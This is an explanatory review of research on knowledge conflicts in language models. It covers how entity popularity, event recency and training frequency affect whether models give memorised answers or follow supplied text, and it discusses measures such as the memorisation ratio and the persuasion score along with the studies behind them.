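# How entity popularity, event recency and training frequency affect whether language models follow memory or context

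## Memorised answers, supplied text and how their conflict is measured

A knowledge conflict occurs when text in a language model's prompt supports a different answer from the one the model gives from its training alone. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) formalised the problem in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Later studies have found that some models mostly repeat the trained answer, while others mostly copy the supplied one. Researchers have tied the outcome to how famous the entity in the question is, how recent the event or change is, and how often the claim appeared in the training text.

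### Where the two answers come from

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, often trillions of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts its weights (usually billions of numbers) to make the word that actually came next more probable. After training on enough sentences about Hungary, the model gives "Budapest" the highest probability after "The capital of Hungary is". Researchers call knowledge stored in the weights parametric knowledge, because weights are also called parameters. The memorised answer is the one the model gives from this knowledge when the prompt contains no helpful text.

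A memorised answer can be wrong or out of date. Developers stop collecting training text at a date called the training cutoff, and release the model later. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, list a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, so its newest training text was already four months old at release. Retraining is expensive. Augenstein (2025) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a survey of her group's work, that editing single facts in the weights can disturb other facts.

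The usual remedy is to put the missing information in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also counts user instructions and tool outputs as sources of such text, and a user may upload a document or assert something. All of this supplied text is context. The model computes one set of probabilities from the whole prompt, so recall from the weights and copying from the context both affect the same prediction.

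*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) pairs countries with other countries' capitals to build nearly 63,000 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" (punctuation adjusted). The memorised answer is Warsaw and the context supports London, so the model can follow memory, follow the context or give some other answer. Contradictions between retrieved passages are a different problem, as are contradictions in training text. The latter can leave a model without a stable memorised answer, which Augenstein calls intra-memory conflict.

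Neither memory nor context should win every time. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example where context should win: Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model with an earlier cutoff will still answer "Argentina", and one sentence about the final is enough to correct it if the model uses that sentence. But a model that always followed its context would also accept a false sentence saying that Poland's capital is London. False text reaches prompts through bad retrieval, honest mistakes and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where a model will process it. The right source also depends on the user's request. In *Task Matters* (2025), the same passage helped or harmed performance depending on whether the task called for an answer from the passage or from the model's own knowledge. Judging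 a high rate of following the context therefore requires knowing which source was right and which one the user wanted. Augenstein treats when context should overwrite memory as an open question.

### Popularity, training frequency and recency

None of the three properties is easy to observe directly, so studies use stand-ins.

Studies nearly always measure entity popularity by Wikipedia page views. Longpre and colleagues used monthly views, as did *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). Its least popular group of subjects had between 27 and 373 views a month, and its most popular group had between 2,893 and 492,490. Page views measure public attention, but many papers, including *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), use them as a proxy for how often a subject appeared in training, which is a separate quantity.

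Measuring training frequency requires a count over the training text itself. Researchers can count a name ("Poland"), a pair of names in the same document ("Poland" and "Warsaw") or a claim ("the capital of Poland is Warsaw"), and these counts can differ widely. A corpus could hold millions of football results and recipes that mention Poland but hardly any sentences about its capital, and a document that mentions both Poland and Warsaw may be a train timetable. Yu and colleagues searched the 210 million documents of the Pile, a public training corpus, for country names, city names and pairs of the two within a document, but did not count claims. When they report an effect of the frequency of "London", they mean how often the name appears, not how often the text falsely states that London is Poland's capital, which it may never do.

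Names are hard to count because they have variants, some of which are also ordinary words, such as "us" for the United States. The counts are also very uneven. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of one open model and found that a handful, such as the United States and France, were mentioned far more often than the rest. Most developers do not publish their training text, so Fouilhé and colleagues, who tested 31 models, used a general word-frequency list compiled from web, Wikipedia and news text. That list measures frequency in English generally, and applying it to any given model assumes that the model's training text has similar frequencies.

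Recency can mean the date of an event or the tendency of a fact to change. For dates, researchers compare the event with the model's training cutoff. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) sorts 3,629 questions into events from January 2020 to April 2024 and events from November 2024 to April 2026, with the later group falling after the cutoffs of the models tested. The questions come from *TiEBe* (2025), a collection of questions about notable events, each dated by its event. The fact in the question can be older than that date, as in an item from April 2026 that asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. For the tendency to change, a common proxy is the number of edits to an entry in Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia. An edit count doesn't show when the fact last changed, and for a settled fact such as a film's director it mostly reflects editor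 activity, as Jeripity Venkata argues.

A model's knowledge can also decline well before its stated training cutoff. Li and colleagues asked models four-option questions about financial facts from each month, with no documents in the prompt. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 began to fall for facts from October 2025 and reached its low level only for facts from June 2026, the month Anthropic gives as the cutoff. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the latest events have had the least time to be written about before the cutoff. Another is that new web crawls contain a lot of old text, as Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data*. They checked which month's versions of Wikipedia articles each model predicted best. The RedPajama model best predicted versions from 2019, although its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from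 March 2023.

Recency is hard to separate from training frequency, because recent years can appear less often in training text than earlier ones. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases of the form "In 2008" in the training text of the open OLMo2 models. The text ran to December 2023, but the most frequent year was 2008 in the main stage of training and 2010 in a smaller later stage. They then gave the models prompts about the "most recent" holder of a title or host of an event, for 18 facts that change regularly. Before being tuned to follow instructions, the models completed 4% of the prompts with the current answer and 81% with a real but older one. A large volume of text about past holders would produce that pattern, but so would old articles containing the phrase "most recent".

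Popularity and training frequency are also correlated, since famous entities get written about more, but the strength of the correlation depends on the sample. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between popularity scores and mentions in the Pile for 525 concepts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found one of only about 0.35 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. The most thorough comparison, *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026), counted mentions of 2,000 entities in a 7.4-trillion-token training corpus (a token is a word or piece of a word) and found an average rank correlation of about 0.76 with page views. However, its sample contained only the 200 rarest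 and the 200 most frequent of 5,000 entities of each type, and leaving out the middle inflates a correlation. The correlation was 0.10 within the rare half and 0.41 within the frequent half, though the narrower range lowers these figures. Page views can therefore distinguish France from a village, but they are a poor guide to which of two villages appeared more often in the training data.

Edit counts had no correlation with page views across the 450 subjects in Jeripity Venkata's sample (r = −0.002). Edit counts therefore cannot explain an effect of page views in that sample, though training frequency easily could.

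### Three ways to score a conflict

The simplest measure is the context-following rate, the share of conflicts in which the model gives the context's answer. If a model answers "London" to 60 of 100 prompts like the one about Poland, the rate is 60%.

Longpre and colleagues introduced the memorisation ratio, which uses only the answers that match one of the two sources:

memorisation ratio = memorised answers / (memorised answers + context answers)

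The memorisation ratio and the context-following rate need not add up to 1, because models also give answers that match neither source. Suppose one model gives 50 memorised answers and 50 context answers, while another gives 20 of each and 60 that match neither, such as "Kraków" or "I don't know". Both have a memorisation ratio of 0.5, but the context-following rate is 50% for the first and 20% for the second. Comparing a ratio from one paper with a rate from another is therefore misleading when answers that match neither source are common.

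Both measures look only at the final answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to see how far a context moves the probabilities underneath, and defined the persuasion score as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each possible answer, take its probability with the context, multiply by the natural logarithm of that probability divided by the probability without the context, and add up the results:

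persuasion score = Σ p(answer with context) × ln [ p(answer with context) / p(answer without context) ]

The unit is the nat. A score of zero means that the context changed nothing. (Averaging over many contexts for one question about one entity gives the susceptibility score.)

Suppose Warsaw and London are the only possible answers. Without context, a model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the false sentence changes these to 0.2 and 0.8. The score is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = −0.301 + 1.664, or about 1.36 nats. A model that started at 0.5 and 0.5 and also ended at 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) = −0.183 + 0.376, or about 0.19 nats.

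| Warsaw / London without context | Warsaw / London with context | Persuasion score (nats) | More probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 1.36 | London |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.19 | London |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.41 | Warsaw |

The top two rows end with identical probabilities, so the models would answer "London" equally often, yet one score is seven times the other. In the bottom row the model keeps its memorised answer, and the score is still twice that of the undecided model that switched. A larger persuasion score need not mean more context-following, because the score also depends on how sure the model was to begin with. This complicates research on popularity, since models tend to be surer about famous entities. The score also doesn't show which answer the context favoured. A context that moved the undecided model to 0.8 for Warsaw would produce the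 same 0.19.

Du and colleagues tested how well the persuasion score tracks answers in one model, Pythia-6.9B. For 59% of open queries, but only 34% of yes–no queries, scores were significantly higher for contexts whose answer the model adopted than for contexts that left its original answer unchanged. The score is therefore only loosely related to the model's answer, and persuasion scores cannot substitute for context-following rates.

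### The closed-book test

All three measures rely on the model having memorised an answer that can compete with the supplied text. If the question is about Micronesia instead of Poland, a model that answers "London" may have memorised the correct capital, Palikir, but followed the text, or it may never have memorised the capital. To tell these cases apart, researchers ask the question without any context, which is called the closed-book test.

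A low rate of memorised answers is evidence that a model favours context over memory only if the model knew the answers in the first place. Fouilhé and colleagues found that small models almost never gave the memorised answer when a prompt named the wrong author for a book. But without the false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters got none of the authors right. Models from about 1.4 billion parameters up recalled at least 85% of the facts about capitals and official languages, so false statements about those facts usually did conflict with a memorised answer.

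Lai and Huang ran the test on every question for every model, and counted an item as known if the model answered it correctly unaided. They then showed each model a false passage and told it to use both sources and give the answer it believed correct. On the earlier group of events, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 33.1% of its known items and 76.4% of its unknown ones. The pooled figure of 42.7% hides this difference. Pooling also distorts comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V3 adopted 79.9% of the false answers overall, but it had known only 749 of 1,825 items, against 1,422 for GPT-5.1. If DeepSeek-V3 had known as many items as GPT-5.1 and kept its own adoption rates for known and unknown items, its overall rate would have been about 69%. Roughly ten points of the gap between the two models therefore come from what they had memorised rather than how they treat a false passage.

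The same problem affects any claim about entity popularity. If models follow the context more often for obscure entities, that may be because the memorised answer is weak or because there is none, and only a closed-book test can separate these. Not all studies run one. Jeripity Venkata first asked each question without a passage and recorded the answer. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), which presents some entities as pictures, dropped every item where the model failed to recognise the entity or recall the fact. Longpre and colleagues instead kept the questions that a model had answered correctly when given the original passage. For a question outside the model's training set, this shows that the model could find the answer in a passage, but not whether it could have answered without one.

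Closed-book tests also have weaknesses. Models sometimes work out an answer instead of recalling it. OpenAI's o4-mini, with a cutoff of June 2024, correctly answered that the Boko Haram insurgency had lasted 17 years by April 2026, which takes only a start date and a subtraction. Lai and Huang's unknown group mixes abstentions with wrong answers, but a firmly memorised wrong answer can conflict with the supplied text just as a correct one can. Dropping the unknown items removes mostly obscure entities and keeps only the obscure ones that the model happened to learn, which can make an effect of popularity look smaller than it is. One correct answer also does not show whether "Warsaw" had a probability of 0.9 or barely more than 0.5.

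## First tests with altered passages and famous entities

The early experiments tested question-answering systems, not chatbots. In 2021, these systems usually combined a retriever, which searched Wikipedia for a relevant passage, with a reader, a language model that took the question and the passage and produced a short answer. Longpre and colleagues used Google's T5 as the reader and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. T5 could therefore have memorised an answer from its general training text or from the fine-tuning question-and-answer pairs.

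### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre and colleagues used name-recognition software to find questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. They then replaced every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another name and changed nothing else. In one passage, the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April 1917. When they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", the model still answered that the United States had fought Germany.

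The researchers made four kinds of substitution, illustrated below with a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. They graded 80 to 100 passages of each kind for fluency themselves, and rated 98% of the unaltered passages fluent.

| Substitution | What replaces the answer | Example | Graded fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Another answer of the same type from the same question set | Mary Quant | 84% |
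| Type swap | An answer of a different type from the same question set | the United Nations | 16% |
| Popularity | A Wikidata entity of the same type, with page views in a chosen range | John Wayne | 98% |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% |

Aliases create no conflict and type swaps are deliberate nonsense, so the main results come from corpus substitution.

Many answers in the held-out part of Natural Questions also occur in its training set, so Longpre and colleagues split the held-out questions by whether the answer had appeared in T5's fine-tuning data. The memorisation ratio was 27.1% for answers that had appeared there and 1.5% for answers that had not. On the fine-tuning questions themselves, the ratio was 29.5%.

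This is a crude early result about training frequency, since it only compares answers that occurred at least once in the fine-tuning data with answers that never did. It is hard to interpret because, without a closed-book test, nobody knows how many of the unseen answers T5 had memorised from its general training text. Answers that recur across a question set are also likely to be better known than answers that occur once, so the split may partly separate famous answers from obscure ones.

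Larger readers repeated memorised answers more often. The ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion, on both the fine-tuning questions and held-out questions with familiar answers. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same tendency in their 31 models, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and the rate of memorised answers, although model families differed a lot.

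Longpre and colleagues nearly removed the effect by adding altered passages to the fine-tuning data, with the substitute as the correct answer. The memorisation ratio for familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%, and accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%. The ratio therefore depends on how a reader learned to use passages as well as on what it memorised.

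### Substitutes of different popularity

To test the effect of popularity, Longpre and colleagues ranked the people in Wikidata by monthly Wikipedia page views and divided them into five groups of equal size. For every question with a person as its answer, they made five altered passages, each naming someone from a different group. The more popular the substitute, the more often T5 gave it as the answer, rather than the original answer or something else. This held for the fine-tuning questions and for held-out questions with familiar answers, but the substitute's popularity predicted T5's behaviour less well when the original answer was unfamiliar.

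A famous name in the passage made T5 more likely to follow the context. In the prompt about Poland and London, testing this means replacing London with a less famous city, while most later studies would replace Poland, the entity in the question, with a less famous country. The usual prediction is that a famous entity in the question makes a model more likely to follow memory, which could also be true because it concerns a different name in the prompt.

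The comparison is fairly clean, because the five versions of a passage differ only in one name, but some of the apparent effect of popularity could come from copying errors. The scoring required an exact match, and a rare name is probably harder to copy correctly than "John Wayne". The researchers read 40 corpus-substitution answers that matched neither source, and about one in eight was a version of the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam".

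### PopQA and the decision to retrieve

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, studied the popularity of the entity in the question. Existing question sets such as Natural Questions mostly concern popular entities, so they built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from Wikidata. Each fact in Wikidata has a subject, a relation and an object, such as the film *The White Suit*, "director" and Lazar Ristovski. A template for each of 16 relations turns the fact into a question, such as "Who was the director of The White Suit?" They measured a question's popularity by the monthly page views of its subject. Obscure subjects would have dominated a random sample, so they gave more weight to names that occurred often in a sample of web text.

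They first asked ten models the questions without a passage. GPT-3, the strongest, answered about 35% correctly. Accuracy rose with page views for almost every relation, and the correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3 and 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and the much larger GPT-3 scored only 19%. Page views were a weak predictor of accuracy when a model could guess the answer. For example, models often guess a subject's country from the form of its name, and they did well on that relation even for obscure subjects.

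The researchers then added the top passage from a Wikipedia search. This helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model given a passage beat GPT-3 without one. On the most popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without a passage.

Across PopQA, the retrieved passage corrected a wrong answer from GPT-3 on 17% of questions and turned a right answer wrong on 10%. The correct answer appeared in 88% of the passages that helped but only 14% of those that hurt. Many of the harmful passages were about the wrong entity. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered that Michael Shelley was a singer-songwriter when it had no passage, but answered that he was a mathematician when given a passage about a mathematician of the same name.

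Mallen and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule called Adaptive Retrieval, which retrieves a passage only if the subject's page views fall below a threshold. For each relation, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on 75% of the questions, tested it on the other 25%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. In the best version with GPT-3, the model wrote its own background passage before answering questions about subjects above the threshold. This version reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they answered so few questions correctly from memory that retrieval was nearly always the better choice.

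This study compared accuracy with and without retrieval, but it did not deliberately introduce conflicts between passages and the model's memory. The threshold is the popularity above which a model answers more accurately from memory than with a retrieved passage. Even a model that always copied its passage would have such a threshold if the search sometimes returned the wrong passage, so the threshold is not evidence that models resist false text about famous entities.

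The published percentages even suggest the opposite. They imply that for about 13% of PopQA questions, GPT-3 could answer correctly from memory but received a passage that did not contain the answer. With that passage, it got about two thirds of those questions wrong. This error rate doesn't measure how often GPT-3 followed the passage, because a passage can lack the correct answer without supporting a different one.

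### From one passage to a hundred

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested whether the memorisation ratios from 2021 would hold up under more realistic conditions. They objected that the 2021 tests gave the reader only one passage, while working systems gave it up to 100. They repeated the corpus substitution on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Their reader was built on T5, and they replaced the answer in every passage that contained it.

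| Passages per question in fine-tuning | Passages per question in the test | Memorisation ratio, Natural Questions | Memorisation ratio, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14.1% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

For comparison, they list Longpre and colleagues' single-passage result on a different version of Natural Questions, where the model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time, a ratio of 27% (17 / (17 + 47)).

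Readers given more passages had lower memorisation ratios, but mostly because of how they were fine-tuned. For the 100-passage condition, Chen and colleagues used a reader that its developers had fine-tuned, and it seldom repeated memorised answers even when tested with only one passage. On Natural Questions, a single retrieved passage contained the correct answer 48.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for a set of 100. A reader that often finds no answer in its passage during fine-tuning has to learn to answer without the passage. Longpre and colleagues had already seen ratios rise when they fine-tuned T5 on less relevant passages.

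Most of the remaining memorised answers seem to have come from the fine-tuning questions. With all passages altered, the ratio on Natural Questions was 4.1% for answers that had occurred in fine-tuning and 0.5% for those that had not. Chen and colleagues concluded that the effect came almost exclusively from fine-tuning. If so, these early ratios show little about the effect of a name or claim's frequency in a model's general training text, which is what most later work on training frequency measures.

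Memory still influenced the reader's answers when the passages disagreed. After the researchers altered a random half of the passages containing the answer, the reader gave the original answer on 52% of the Natural Questions items and the substitute on 25%. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%.

### How the passage is written

The main rival explanation for the resistance Longpre and colleagues saw is that their altered passages were unconvincing. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* by comparing passages with swapped names to passages written from scratch. They asked eight models the PopQA questions without a passage, then had each model write background supporting its answer. To create the first kind of conflicting passage, they replaced the answer in that background with a random name of the same type. For the second, ChatGPT wrote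 a fluent new passage supporting a different answer. They dropped cases where a model abstained at first or changed its answer after reading its own background, so the remaining memorised answers were fairly firm.

The models tended to keep their memorised answers when the passages had swapped names, above all ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, but rarely did when the passages were fluent. When the prompt contained two passages supporting the other answer and none supporting the memorised one, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4, and it ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% across the eight models. Because Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of conflict on the same models, differences between models can't explain the contrast. Jeripity Venkata also attributes the gap between the 2021 and 2023 papers to the quality of the evidence, but mistakenly cites 47%, the share of substitute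 answers in the 2021 test, as the share of memorised answers.

Swapping only the name in a passage can exaggerate how strongly a model resists context. After one such edit, a passage about Washington D.C. read "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." ChatGPT answered that the capital was Washington D.C. The scoring counts this as following memory over context, but "USA's capital" and the monument's name in the passage both make "Washington" a more probable answer, and only the swapped name favours London. In a passage written to support London, the surrounding details would favour London too.

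Some substitutes were also absurd. Chen and colleagues found a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving where the answer had been replaced with "Heartbreak Hotel". But more sensible names did not make their reader follow the passages more. On 448 ambiguous questions, they replaced the answer in every passage with a real alternative answer, and the reader gave the original answer 5.8% of the time, compared with 2.4% with random names. That fits the idea that the unedited text around the name matters more than which name is used.

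Leftover details could also distort comparisons between famous and obscure entities. A model has probably learned more associations with Washington than with a small town, so an edited passage about Washington may contain more cues to the original answer. Those cues could account for part of any apparent effect of popularity on memory. The popularity substitution in the 2021 study largely avoids this problem because all five versions of a passage kept the same surrounding text.

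*MemoReason* (2026) offers some indirect support from newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers replaced a growing share of the names in documents with invented ones and gave the models reasoning tasks about the text. Accuracy fell, then partly recovered once more than half of the names were invented, so a mixture of familiar and invented names was harder than invented names alone. The researchers did not measure whether wrong answers came from memory.

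The amount of detail in a passage, as well as its coherence, affects whether a model follows it. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its memorised answer and one supporting a conflicting answer, and it chose the conflicting answer 56.7% of the time. When they cut the conflicting passage down to the bare answer, that fell to 18.8%. Cutting the passage for the memorised answer in the same way made almost no difference.

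Later work mostly confirms that fluent passages are persuasive. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced one-sentence false statements with coherent passages of about 120 tokens, the probability of the context's answer rose in all 31 models. The median increase was 0.19 and the smallest was 0.01. They also found that coherence can't fully explain the effect. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, putting unrelated prose about plant cells between a false statement and the question raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93%. In several other models, unrelated prose had the opposite effect.

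Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave the conflict passages from the 2023 study to five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used only questions that all five models answered correctly without a passage. The models still usually adopted the passage's answer, though they did so least often on FaithEval, a test whose passages make openly counterfactual claims.

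### Popularity when passages disagree

Xie and colleagues also found that, when a prompt contained one passage for the memorised answer and one against it, models kept the memorised answer more often if the question was about a more popular entity. GPT-4's memorisation ratio was about 62% overall and reached 80% for questions about the most popular entities. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War between Knowledge*, likewise found that models given retrieved text favoured common knowledge and evidence that agreed with their memory.

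In these prompts, the context also supported the memorised answer, so the 80% does not mean that GPT-4 ignored the context four times out of five. The accuracy of the memorised answers also confounds the comparison between popular and obscure entities. Xie and colleagues used the true answer for the opposing passage when a model's memorised answer was wrong, and a false one when it was right. Since models know more about popular entities, the opposing passages about those entities were more often false. GPT-4 may have kept more of its answers about famous entities partly because more of them were correct.

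## Counts of names and claims in training text

Researchers need access to a model's training text to compare its answers with how often a name appears in that text. They have this access for Pythia, a family of models that the non-profit research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile.

### Countries and false capitals

Yu and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on prompts that stated false capitals for 248 countries and territories. These models had no further training in following instructions or answering from passages. The researchers also tested GPT-2, but counts from the Pile only approximate those in GPT-2's training text, which OpenAI did not release.

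For each prompt, the researchers made four counts in the training text. For the prompt that calls London the capital of Poland, they counted "Poland", "Poland" together with "Warsaw", "London", and "London" together with its own country. For each count, they then sorted the prompts into ten bins of about 6,200. Beijing was in the top bin for capitals. For country-capital pairs, China and Beijing were in the top bin, and Guinea-Bissau and Bissau were in the bottom one.

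Each model generated a full sentence, and the researchers checked which city it contained. Pythia-1.4B gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the false one 26%, a memorisation ratio of 62%. That leaves 31% of answers with neither city, although the paper says elsewhere that the models' answers included one of the two cities at least 80% of the time.

The more often a country appeared in the Pile, the more often the models gave its memorised capital and the less often they gave the false one in the prompt. Larger models gave more memorised answers overall. This increase appeared first for the most frequent countries, and appeared for rarer ones only in larger models.

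The prompts paired every country with every false capital, so the frequency of the country's name (such as "Poland") is almost unrelated to the frequency of the false capital's name (such as "London"), and an effect of one cannot be a disguised effect of the other. It is harder to tell which property of the country matters. Countries with frequent names also tend to appear often with their capitals, and they differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, the rarest places include Akrotiri and Dhekelia, a British military territory on Cyprus, and a small model could easily misspell an unusual name that it had partly learned. Only an experiment that sets the frequencies can fully rule out such differences.

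The smaller models may also have given fewer memorised answers for rarer countries because they did not know the capitals, which is a good explanation for their results but not a full one for those of Pythia-1.4B. In the closed-book test by Fouilhé and colleagues, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of capitals, so the unknown ones would fill only one and a half of the ten bins even if they all belonged to the rarest countries. When the researchers repeated the test of false capitals on Pythia-1.4B, memorised answers kept rising far beyond that point, from 15% in the third bin to 37% in the fifth and 67% in the tenth. Frequency therefore made a difference even among countries whose capitals the model knew.

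### The frequency of the false answer

The models adopted a frequent false capital such as Beijing less often than a rare one such as Palikir, regardless of how frequent the country in the question was. Longpre and colleagues found the opposite in 2021 with T5, which adopted popular substitutes more often than obscure ones. Both studies varied the name in the context, so their results do conflict.

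Copying errors might explain the 2021 result, but not the result for capitals. A Pythia model also had to spell "Palikir" correctly for the answer to count, so copying errors would have lowered the measured success rate for rare capitals.

The models were also trained differently. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 to find answers in passages, whereas Pythia was trained only to continue text. Such fine-tuning strongly affects how often a model copies from a passage, but it is less clear why it would reverse the effect of a name's fame. Perhaps a model trained to look for a person's name recognises "John Wayne" as a person more readily than an obscure name.

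A more specific explanation is that the task asks about capitals, and a city is normally the capital of only one country. The training text firmly links London to the United Kingdom, so the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" conflicts with what a model has learned about both London and Poland. A small model may have learned nothing about Palikir that conflicts with the false sentence. This restriction did not apply to the people in the 2021 passages, because one person can be the answer to many questions.

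*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models lean towards popular options in multiple-choice questions, which would explain why popular names do better when no such restriction applies. Across 22 models, an entity's page views had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the probability the model assigned to its name when no question was present. A familiar name thus starts with an advantage. In the capitals test, the link between a famous capital and its own country may have outweighed that advantage.

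The task-based explanation fits both results best, but the evidence for it comes from a single relation. A direct test would put famous and obscure people into one-line prompts for Pythia, or false capitals into passages for a reader like T5. Fouilhé and colleagues broke down their results by the frequency of the country in the question but not of the false capital, so their replication does not show which explanation is right.

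### The susceptibility score

Du and colleagues also used Pythia and the Pile, but they measured probabilities instead of counting answers. Their susceptibility score averages the persuasion score over many contexts, to show how easily a model's answer about one entity shifts:

susceptibility score = Σ p(context) × persuasion score of the context

The score also equals a difference between two entropies. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one answer is certain and ln 2 (about 0.69 nats) when two answers are equally likely.

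susceptibility score = entropy of the average answer probabilities − average entropy after each context

The average is over all the contexts. The two formulas give the same result only if the baseline for the persuasion score is this average, as in the formal definition, rather than the probabilities for the question alone.

Since entropy is never negative, the score lies between zero and the entropy of the average. Each invented case below has two possible answers and two equally likely contexts that support different answers.

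| Case | Probability of the first answer after context 1 | After context 2 | Highest possible score (nats) | Susceptibility score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm memorised answer | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| No memorised answer, context followed | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| No memorised answer, context ignored | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |

A model that has not memorised an answer can have a high score or a score of zero, so low familiarity makes it possible for the context to influence the model but does not guarantee it.

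The researchers took 122 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or a person's university, from YAGO, a public database of facts. For each kind, they used 50 real entities and 50 invented by GPT-4, such as a person called Udo König. They dropped invented names that appeared in the training text. They wrote 600 one-sentence contexts for each kind of question. A third made a plain statement, a third added a word such as "definitely", and a third denied the statement. To save computing time, they looked only at the probabilities of the next token, so they could not distinguish between answers that begin with the same token.

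In Pythia-6.9B, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility scores than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open queries and 61 of the yes–no queries. The difference generally grew with model size, and the 70-million-parameter model showed no significant difference for any query. To explain the remaining queries in Pythia-6.9B, Du and colleagues suggest that the model had learned little about the real entities in them. They found some support for this: the difference was somewhat smaller where the real entities were rarer.

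An invented person does not appear in the training text and has no correct answer to memorise. The comparison with real entities therefore shows that knowing something about an entity matters, but it gives little evidence on whether a thousand mentions make a model less susceptible to context than a hundred do. To test this, the researchers counted how often each real entity appeared within 50 words of its correct answer in about a third of the Pile. The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23, which means the count accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank.

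The correlation is so weak because susceptibility scores varied widely among rare pairs of entity and answer, from stable to easily swayed. As the pairs became more frequent, the highest scores fell, so a frequent pair was unlikely to be highly susceptible. The researchers saw the same pattern when they replaced the counts with the number of facts that YAGO lists for the entity under the relation in question.

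These results also reflect conflict between memory and context less directly than they first appear to. Each entity appears in only six of the 600 contexts, two of those six are denials, and the average weights every context equally. For a question about Poland, the other 594 contexts are about other places. Contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were more persuasive for nearly all the open queries, but they would have to be 99 times as persuasive on average to contribute half of the score. Susceptibility therefore largely measures how much statements about other entities affect an answer. Low susceptibility for a famous country does not show that the model would reject a false sentence about that country.

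### The replication on 31 models

In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues published a replication of the capitals test with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They used Pythia and GPT-2 again and added two newer families, Qwen3 from Alibaba and Ministral-3 from Mistral. They used the general word-frequency list described earlier instead of counts from training text.

They counted a model as supporting the original finding if it met two conditions. The rank correlation between a country's frequency and the share of memorised answers had to be at least 0.3, and the share had to be at least five percentage points higher in the most frequent tenth of countries than in the rarest tenth. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions, nine met only one and five met neither. Of the 14 models that fell short, the researchers classed seven as weak support, six as flat and one, Qwen3-Base-14B, as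 weakly reversed. ("Base" marks a model before its developer trains it to act as an assistant.)

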